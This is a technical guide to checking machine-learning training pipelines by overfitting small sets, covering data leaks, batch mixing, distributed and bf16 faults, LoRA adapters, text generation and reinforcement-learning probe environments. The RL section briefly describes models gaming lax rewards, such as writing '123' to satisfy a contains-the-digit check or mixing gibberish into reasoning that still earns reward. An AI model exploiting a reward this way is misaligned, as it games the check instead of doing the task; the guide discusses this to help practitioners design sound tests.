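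| Pipeline | Loss on one repeated batch | Loss on fresh random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Near 0 | Near 3.30 |
| Leaks the next character | Near 0 | Near 0 |

A related fault is a missing attention mask, which lets a transformer use inputs from later positions. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy suggests using gradients to check which inputs an output depends on. For example, the gradient of the output at position 5 with respect to the input at any later position should be exactly zero. This check wouldn't expose the off-by-one error, because the output is allowed to depend on the input at its own position, and the error is that this input already contains the answer.

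The opposite fault is an input that has no effect on the output. Karpathy recommends training once with all the inputs set to zero, which should give a worse result than training on the real data. With ten equally common classes, the loss in that run should level off at 2.30. If it goes lower, the labels must be reaching the network by some other route. If real inputs do no better than zeros, the network isn't using them.

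The test is less useful when a model has several inputs and could memorise the answers from one of them. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures can memorise the answers to eight different questions without using the pictures. The small set can prevent this if it pairs each of four questions with two pictures that give different answers. A network that ignores the pictures then can't get its loss below ln 2 = 0.69. The same method works for a table of numbers if no single column distinguishes all the examples.

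torchtest2 looks for ignored inputs directly. It combines all of the model's outputs into one number with random weights and takes the gradient of that number with respect to each input. An input feature whose gradient is zero for every example has no effect. Token ids are whole numbers and have no gradient, so the library swaps them between examples and checks that the outputs change. Gwardys had to repeat the gradient test after one update, because some healthy networks start with an output layer of zeros that hides every input.

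Examples can also affect one another when they shouldn't. Karpathy has come across this several times and notes that the network usually still trains, because it learns to ignore the other examples. Gwardys found such a fault in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. The model divides each image into windows and gives every window a summary of its whole image. With two images, A and B, of three windows each, the windows were in the order A, A, A, B, B, B, but the code assigned the summaries in the order A, B, A, B, A, B, so some windows received the summary of the wrong image.

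Each image's scores depended on which other images were in the batch, varying by up to 0.01 when the average size of a score was 0.21. In a correct model of a similar type, the difference was at most 0.0000001. The wrong summaries don't prevent the model from memorising a batch that never changes, because they never change either. Replacing one function call fixed the fault.

To find this kind of mixing, torchtest2 replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for the other examples stay the same. Unlike the gradient test, this works for text. It flagged CLIP, where the mixing is intentional because the model learns by comparing every image with every caption in the batch.

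### Code the check never runs

A test that repeats a single batch on one GPU skips much of the code that a large training run uses. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to test the training of newly released language models. On five models and three training frameworks, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed Amazon's convergence checks, which train for 100 updates on realistic data and look for stable progress. Those checks were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of these was silent. Tests that compared one part of the training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems.

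A simple check leaves out features such as gradient accumulation, which splits a batch that doesn't fit in memory into parts, adds up their gradients and then makes one update. If one part contains 10 tokens that count toward the loss and another contains 90, averaging the loss within each part and then averaging the two results makes each token in the small part count nine times as much as a token in the large one. Running the check with accumulation turned on doesn't reveal this error, because a network that has memorised every token has a loss near zero under any weighting. It does reveal code that clears the gradients between parts, because the network then learns only the last part.

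A better test is to compute the gradient of one batch all at once and again in parts, with dropout and batch normalisation off. The two gradients should agree to within rounding error. Amazon's system checks the same thing by recalculating the loss and the weight update separately at higher precision.

When training uses several GPUs, each process should read a different part of the data. If eight processes all read the same examples, for example, the loss still falls, but the average of their gradients is just the gradient of one process's batch, and each pass covers only an eighth of the data. Logging the index of every example that each process reads will show whether any are missing or repeated.

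A run can also succeed when some gradients are wrong. In one of Wen and colleagues' cases, some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their correct gradient when the model was split across eight GPUs, because the code added up the GPUs' contributions twice. Adam largely cancels a constant factor like this, so the loss may look normal, but gradient clipping, which depends on the size of the whole gradient, will not work as intended. In an example from *TTrace* (2025), the loss and gradient size of a distributed run with a silent bug stayed close to those of a correct run for many steps.

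Some faults depend on the learning rate. In one of Amazon's tests, a run kept its weights in the 16-bit format bf16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that an update should have changed stayed the same.

A pipeline that keeps its weights in bf16 can pass the check at one learning rate and barely train at another, because small updates round away. Between 0.0156 and 0.0313, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 changes only if the update is larger than half of that, about 0.00006. An update of 0.000005 leaves the weight unchanged, but it does move at a learning rate of 0.0003, which is common for overfit checks. Before the full run, the practitioner should make one update with the real settings and count how many weights changed.

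An overfit check rarely includes saving and reloading the model, but a long run may have to restart many times. Wen and colleagues found five silent problems with resuming. In one, the optimiser lost its step count, and the loss after the restart differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeating the uninterrupted run changed its loss by at most 0.02%.

Adam uses the step count to correct for its running averages starting at zero. If a restart restores the averages but resets the count to one, Adam corrects averages that no longer need it. With the usual settings and steady gradients, the first update after the restart is about a third of its proper size, and the tenth is about 15%. To test for this, the practitioner can train for 20 updates, save, and train for 20 more, then load the saved copy and repeat the last 20 with the same data. The two sets of losses should match.

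A run can also succeed when pretrained weights have been loaded incorrectly. When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, it swapped the rows and columns of 32 weight matrices. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their shapes. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell and the run passed the convergence checks, which didn't test the loss value itself. Comparing the starting loss with the expected one would have revealed the error.

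Learning-rate schedules are off during the check, so it does not catch mistakes in them. A common mistake with gradient accumulation is to advance the schedule once per micro-batch instead of once per update. With four micro-batches per update, a schedule meant to reach zero after 10,000 updates gets there after 2,500. The practitioner can find this mistake without training by running the schedule code for the planned number of updates and plotting the learning rate.

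Compilers, which rewrite a model's code to make it faster, may also be turned off during a quick check, which would then miss any bugs they introduce. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes such bugs as a critical but little-studied source of wrong results. Comparing the losses and gradients from the same batch with and without compilation takes little effort and can help catch them.

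### Comparing with a reference

The hardest faults to find lower the quality of the model by a few points. The CIFAR-10 network with the double softmax reached 83%, which looks respectable unless you know that the correct program reaches 89%. The best protection is to reproduce a published result with the same pipeline before training anything new. For a task without published results, Karpathy suggests labelling some test data twice and treating one set of labels as predictions for the other, to estimate roughly how well a person would do.

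Detecting small differences in accuracy requires repeated runs. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical training runs with fixed random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Ben Braiek and Khomh's CIFAR-10 network with faulty augmentation ended 2.9 points below the correct one, so a single run of each might not have been enough to tell them apart. Their paper also reports the same two accuracies, 99.24% and 86.28%, for both class imbalance and faulty augmentation, so one pair may be a copying error.

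Comparing gradients is more precise than comparing final accuracy. Amazon's system runs one training step on the first few layers of a model and compares the gradient g with the gradient g_ref from an independent implementation on a CPU:

s = |g − g_ref| / |g_ref|

It does this for each group of layers. Two correct runs never agree perfectly, so the system first measures how much s varies from rounding and from repeating the run. It reports a fault when s is more than four times the larger of these two variations. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, s was at most 3.44 times that variation for correct code and at least 4.35 times for steps that failed because of a known defect. The margin is fairly narrow, so another project would need to measure its own noise before using the same limit.

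TrainCheck, a 2025 research tool, checks a run against rules derived from recordings of correct pipelines. According to Gwardys, it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration. Someone writing a new kind of model may not have correct pipelines to derive the rules from.

Software that learns to recognise faults from loss curves has a similar limitation. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, collected 5,542 training runs with planted faults from 38 programs and trained a classifier to identify four types of fault. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each type, was 0.47 on new runs of programs it had trained on and 0.28 on other programs. Guessing would give 0.25. Much of what it learned was specific to the programs it trained on. The loss exploded in only 219 of the 4,980 runs that completed at least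 one pass through the training data, so few of the faults were obvious from that alone.

For a completely new architecture, there may be no independent implementation to compare with. Amazon's team had this problem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and did not judge its layers in the gradient test. They considered comparing the gradients under different settings of the same framework, but a mistake in the shared model code would affect both sides. Karpathy's advice for writing new code helps here. He first writes a slow version with explicit loops, which is easier to get right, and then checks that the fast version gives the same numbers.

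## Language models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A classifier does the same calculation in training and in use, so a near-zero loss on ten photographs means that it will label those photographs correctly. A language model in training predicts each token from the true text before it (teacher forcing), but in use it predicts each token from text that includes its own earlier output (free-running generation). The training loss measures only how well it predicts from the true text, so an overfit check on a text generator should also include reading what the model writes.

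### What a low loss guarantees about the output

Suppose a model has memorised a text so well that, given the true text so far, its top choice is the correct token at every position. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top choice, should then reproduce the whole text, because each correct token leaves the model with the same context it saw in training.

Exposure bias is a popular explanation for bad output. A model that has only read correct text may not recover from its own mistakes, so one wrong token leads to more. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that the total error over T generated tokens is between Tε and T²ε, where ε is the average error per token when the model reads the true text. The lower limit applies if mistakes never cause further mistakes. In GPT-2's open-ended writing, greedy decoding produced about 61% more error than the lower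 limit. On a memorised text, however, ε is the training loss, so both limits shrink to zero along with it, which limits how much bad output exposure bias can explain.

Real losses stop a little above zero, and for long texts the difference matters. If a text has T tokens and an average loss of L, a model that samples its tokens at random from its own probabilities reproduces the text with probability e^(−TL). For 200 tokens:

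| Average loss per token | Chance of reproducing the whole text |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000002% |
| 0.01 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 98% |

On a loss curve that starts near 10.8, a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 is too small to see. This may be why some practitioners see generated text improve for thousands of updates after the loss seems to have levelled off.

Greedy decoding tolerates a higher loss, because it reproduces the training answer if the loss on every token is below ln 2 = 0.69. A single token can still make the output wrong. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a case in which one early token is hard to predict and the rest follow from it. Suppose a 200-token answer starts with a choice between two routes, and the model has learned everything except which route to choose. Its loss is 0.69 on one token and almost zero on the other 199, an average of 0.0035, yet half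 of its sampled answers are wrong. Printing the largest single-token loss reveals the problem.

### Faults that only generation exposes

If the model gets every token right under teacher forcing but writes the wrong text, the generation code probably does something the training code doesn't. Four mismatches are common.

Training texts normally end with a stop token, which signals the end of generation. Many pipelines reuse this token as padding, then exclude all padding from the loss. This also excludes the real stop token, so the model never learns to stop. Its loss can go to zero even though every output continues with nonsense after the right answer.

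The prompt used for generation may also differ from the one used in training. If the training prompts end with "Answer:" and the generation code adds a space, the tokeniser may produce different tokens, and the model starts from a context that was not in its training data. Padding can cause a similar problem when prompts of different lengths are batched together. If the code pads on the right, the shorter prompts end in padding tokens, and the model has to continue from those instead of from the question. A limit on the output length can also cut off a correct answer.

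*Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026) defines three measures for memorised text: the share of tokens reproduced correctly, the share of texts reproduced without any error, and the average position of the first error. Suppose a model is tested on two 100-token texts. It gets every token from the 10th onward wrong in the first text, and only the 60th token wrong in the second. Neither text is an exact match, but the model gets about 9% of the tokens right in the first and 99% in the second. The position of the first error also helps to tell these two cases apart.

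| Where the first error occurs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| At the first token of the answer | Different prompt format, or filler on the right |
| At the same position in every long text | Limit on output length |
| Just after the end of the correct text | Stop token left out of the loss |
| At scattered positions | Tokens not fully memorised, or rounding |

Because of rounding, greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a text even when the model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes a method that compresses a text by training a short input from which a fixed language model can reproduce it. Training continued until every token was right under teacher forcing, but greedy generation recovered only about 68–70% of the text with Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B. Teacher forcing processes the whole text at once, while generation processes a growing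 text one token at a time, so the computer adds the same numbers in a different order and gets slightly different sums. Generating with passes of constant length, as in training, recovered most of the missing tokens, but switching to 32-bit numbers did not.

A difference that small can change the output only if the correct token is barely more probable than the next most likely one. Accuracy can be perfect even when the margins are this narrow, which is another reason to require a low loss as well. At a loss of 0.001, the correct token is about 1,000 times as probable as all the others together, a margin far too large for ordinary rounding to reverse.

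Larger gaps also occur between teacher-forced accuracy and recall in greedy generation. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained to forget strings it had memorised. Its recall fell from 100% to 60%, while its teacher-forced accuracy stayed at 90% or 96%, depending on the prompt. Part of the gap arose because the teacher-forced test supplied the first six tokens of each string.

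Teacher forcing is faster than generation, so it makes sense to use it first. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses teacher forcing to screen for memorised text, then 20 greedily generated tokens to confirm it. For an overfit check, the practitioner can generate the whole small set at the end of the run, both one text at a time and in batches. The scores should match, and if they don't, the batching code is the first thing to check.

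### Whether to leave dropout on

The usual advice is to turn dropout off for the check, but some people who train language models now recommend keeping it at about 0.1. They argue that a model without dropout can reach a near-zero loss by relying on a few fragile features. With dropout, the model has to learn each answer in several ways, so its own small errors should throw it off less. Dropout also keeps the gradient from vanishing as early, which leaves more to learn from a longer run.

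This advice is based on two projects whose data were not published. In both, the training loss without dropout went almost to zero, but the generated text was noticeably worse than it should have been. Turning dropout on recovered most of the quality and lowered the training loss. The lower loss is surprising because dropout normally makes a training set harder to fit. The runs without dropout may have stopped too early, or something else may have differed.

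The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because a model that gets every token right under teacher forcing has no errors to recover from when it generates greedily. Dropout could still help if some tokens were wrong, if the correct tokens scored only slightly above the alternatives, or if the generation code prepared the prompt differently. In the last case, dropout would make the model less sensitive to a fault that the check should expose.

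Controlled experiments on dropout have mostly tested models on new text, not on how well they fit their training data. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with about 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Dropout of 0.1 in the feedforward layers raised its average score on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 51.3%. The same rate in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but gave no significant gain on the benchmarks, and a rate of 0.5 in the feedforward layers was too high.

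*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compared a BERT model and two Pythia models trained with and without dropout for a single pass over the data. The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Liu and colleagues still used dropout when they fine-tuned models for more than one pass.

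An overfit check repeats its examples far more often than either experiment did, but its purpose is to memorise them, so a benefit on new text doesn't directly apply. Ordinary dropout doesn't give a model practice with wrong text, because it removes hidden units and leaves the tokens unchanged. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a method that gives this practice by replacing 10% of the tokens the model reads with random ones.

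It is still better to start with dropout off by default, because the lowest possible loss is then easy to calculate and a failure has fewer possible causes. If some tokens are still wrong under teacher forcing, the run needs more updates or has an ordinary fault. If every token is correct under teacher forcing but the generated text is wrong, the next step is to print the tokens that enter the model in training and in generation and find the first difference. After that, a run with dropout at 0.1 is a quick experiment and takes much less work than changing the training method to counter exposure bias. Even if dropout corrects the generated text, the mismatch between training and generation inputs may still be there.

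### Fine-tuning with adapters

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples, often with most of its weights fixed. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Training changes only A and B. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed scale. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its rank-8 adapter has only 65,536.

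A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect before the first update. With dropout off, the first loss must therefore match the original model's loss on the same batch, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the code has probably loaded or set up something incorrectly. Because B starts at zero, A receives no gradient at the first update, so a test that every trainable weight receives a gradient should wait until the second.

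A pretrained model should start with a loss much lower than ln K. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the usual loss on text at around 0.69 per token, or 1 bit, so a starting loss near 10 suggests that the code has loaded the weights or the tokeniser incorrectly. The model may also already know the answers. If the small set consists of famous quotations and the loss starts at 0.02, a final loss of 0.01 is almost no evidence that training works. New examples, such as questions about invented people or random codes assigned to random names, avoid this problem. To pass, the run must close 99% of the gap between the measured starting loss and the floor, which means reaching about 0.007 if the loss starts at 0.69 and the floor is zero.

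An adapter can fail to overfit a small training set because it has too few weights, even if the pipeline is correct. The total loss in the first pass over the data, converted to bits, is an upper limit on the information the adapter has to store. At a loss of 1 bit per token, 1,000 texts of 500 tokens contain at most about 500,000 bits. According to Thinking Machines, a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, or about 6 per bit. A cautious rule is 13 weights per bit, which would require rank 3. For ten such texts, even rank 1 has about 600 weights per bit, so too few weights can't explain a failure.

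Adapters that are nearly full usually slow down before they fail. Thinking Machines trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 and found no distinct level below which the loss couldn't go. Instead, a low-rank adapter followed the same curve as full fine-tuning up to a point that depended on its rank, then learned more slowly. *MoRA* (2024) shows how easy it is to mistake slow learning for failure. The paper tests whether a fine-tuned model can memorise pairs of random identifiers, which contain no pattern to learn. MoRA replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with a different design that has the same number of weights. The table gives the share of characters the model reproduced correctly:

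| Updates | MoRA, rank 8 | MoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.1% | 41.6% |
| 500 | 15.7% | 100% |
| 700 | 87.4% | 100% |
| 900 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who stopped the rank-8 run at 500 updates would have concluded that it couldn't memorise the pairs, although it needed only 400 more. LoRA memorised them more slowly than MoRA with the same number of weights.

Rank also mattered in other experiments. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), a 3-billion-weight Llama model memorised almost none of its medical training records at rank 4, but nearly half of them at rank 1,024 when each record appeared ten times. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that, at a fixed rank, recall got worse as more facts were added, and that this happened sooner at lower ranks. A practitioner who suspects that the adapter is too small can therefore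 halve the small set or double the rank. If neither helps, the cause is probably something else.

A learning rate copied from a full fine-tuning script could make a correct LoRA adapter look broken. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under about 100 updates. The choice of layers could have the same effect. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feedforward layers alone, even with about the same number of weights (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion).

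Dropout is harder to justify for adapters in a short run. Huang and Balestriero (2024) found in *ALLoRA* that even at a dropout rate of 0.05, the average loss over hundreds of random dropout patterns could be far from its expected value. Dropout also slows B's growth away from zero, and A cannot learn much until B has grown. Over a few hundred updates, dropout adds noise and delay with little of its long-run benefit.

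### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, produces an output and a program scores it with a reward. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, rather than teaching the model to copy a correct output. The equivalent of the overfit check is to train on a single prompt or a tiny environment and check that the reward reaches its maximum.

The training loss is no use as a pass mark here. Consider GRPO, a common method for language models, which samples a group of responses to each prompt. It gives each response a weight called its advantage:

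advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If one response in eight is correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the correct one has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. These sum to zero, so the loss can be close to zero while the model is learning quickly. If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. The loss is the same in both cases, so only the reward shows which one occurred.

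#### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight responses to each, for a total of 1,024 attempts. Accuracy on the problem levelled off near 100% within 100 steps. Training on the best single problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from training on one well-chosen mathematics problem.

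The researchers wanted to improve the model, but their experiments also show how to interpret such a run as a check. In one of their problems, the answer is a wind speed labeled 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. Before any training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% were 12.8. At that rate, about 64 of the 1,024 attempts in the first step would earn a reward, which is enough to learn from.

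They then changed the label, and in one run they removed the reward and kept only the entropy bonus, a term that encourages varied output.

| Training signal | Training accuracy converged | Best score on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Label 12.8 | Yes | 74.8% |
| Label 12.7 | Yes | 73.4% |
| Label 4 | Yes | 57.0% |
| A large number the model never guesses | No | 64.4% |
| Entropy bonus only | No | 63.4% |

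The model learned to give the wrong answer 4, just as a classifier can memorise a wrong label. With the label it never guessed, its training accuracy didn't converge, but its MATH500 score still rose by 28 points, about as much as with no reward. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the reward reaches the model, so the practitioner has to check the reward on the training prompt.

A high reward doesn't guarantee sensible output. By step 1,860, the model's reasoning on its one problem had come to mix correct working with meaningless text in several languages. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the meaningless text didn't lower it.

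#### When the model never finds the answer

A correct pipeline will fail this check if the model never samples a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 1,024 attempts in a step fail is (1 − p)^1,024.

| Success rate before training | Chance of no reward in one step |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

Before training, the practitioner should sample a few hundred answers and count the successes. If there are none, the first step is to read the answers, because some may be correct but in a format that the scoring code rejects, which is a fault in the pipeline. The practitioner should also test the scoring code directly on one answer known to be right and one known to be wrong. If the code works and the answers are wrong, the practitioner should use an easier prompt. A prompt with a success rate of about 5% to 50% provides enough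 rewards to learn from at the start and leaves room to improve.

Adapter size rarely explains a failure in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines argue that when the only feedback is a right-or-wrong score, each attempt gives the model at most about 1 bit of information. A run of 100 steps with 1,024 attempts each therefore provides at most about 100,000 bits, far less than a rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights can hold.

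#### Tiny environments

For agents that act over several steps, the usual check is a series of environments so simple that the right result is obvious. An essay by Andy Jones on debugging reinforcement learning made the approach well known, and AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to a software library, includes ready-made versions. Many agents have a second network, the value network, which predicts future reward. The first three environments test that network alone:

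| Environment | What the agent should learn | Where a failure points |
|---|---|---|
| One observation, reward always 1 | The value is 1 | Loss of the value network |
| Reward depends on the observation | A different value for each observation | Learning in the value network |
| Reward arrives one step later | The earlier step is worth slightly less | Discounting of later rewards |
| One observation, reward depends on the action | The better action | Loss or updates of the policy |
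| The right action depends on the observation | The right action each time | Batching, settings or the whole algorithm |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the earlier step in the third environment should have a value of 0.99. AgileRL's sample code allows 1,000 to 5,000 learning steps for each environment.

AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* defines a similar series for language models. The first environment gives a fixed prompt and rewards a fixed digit. In the second, the prompt is 1, 2 or 3, and the correct answers are 2, 3 and 1 respectively. The reward is 1 if the correct digit appears anywhere in the output and −1 otherwise.

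A model that ignores the prompt and always answers 2 gets an average reward of −1/3 in the second environment. But if it always writes "123", it gets the full reward every time, because that output contains every possible answer. The check would then pass even though the model hasn't used its input. Requiring the whole output to match the correct digit prevents this, and some of AgileRL's scripts evaluate the model that way.

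In the last language model environment, which has several turns, the model moves along a line of four positions toward a target. It loses 0.1 for each intermediate move and gains 1 on arrival, so if the target is three moves away, the best possible total is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This maximum corresponds to the loss floor in ordinary training, and a practitioner who expected a total of 1 would look for a fault that doesn't exist. PyTorch's *DEBUGGING RL* likewise recommends testing an algorithm first on small problems whose best possible result is known.

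Randomness in the reward also lowers the best possible result. If the scoring code wrongly rejects a correct answer 10% of the time, a perfect model averages 0.9 on a reward of 0 or 1. The measured average also varies by chance. For a model that is right half the time, its standard error is about 18 percentage points over eight attempts and 1.6 over 1,024. The pipeline should therefore pass only if the average reward over several hundred attempts is close to the best possible value with more than one random seed. If one seed fails while the others pass, its run may have received too few rewards at the start, which the practitioner can check in the log of its first few steps.
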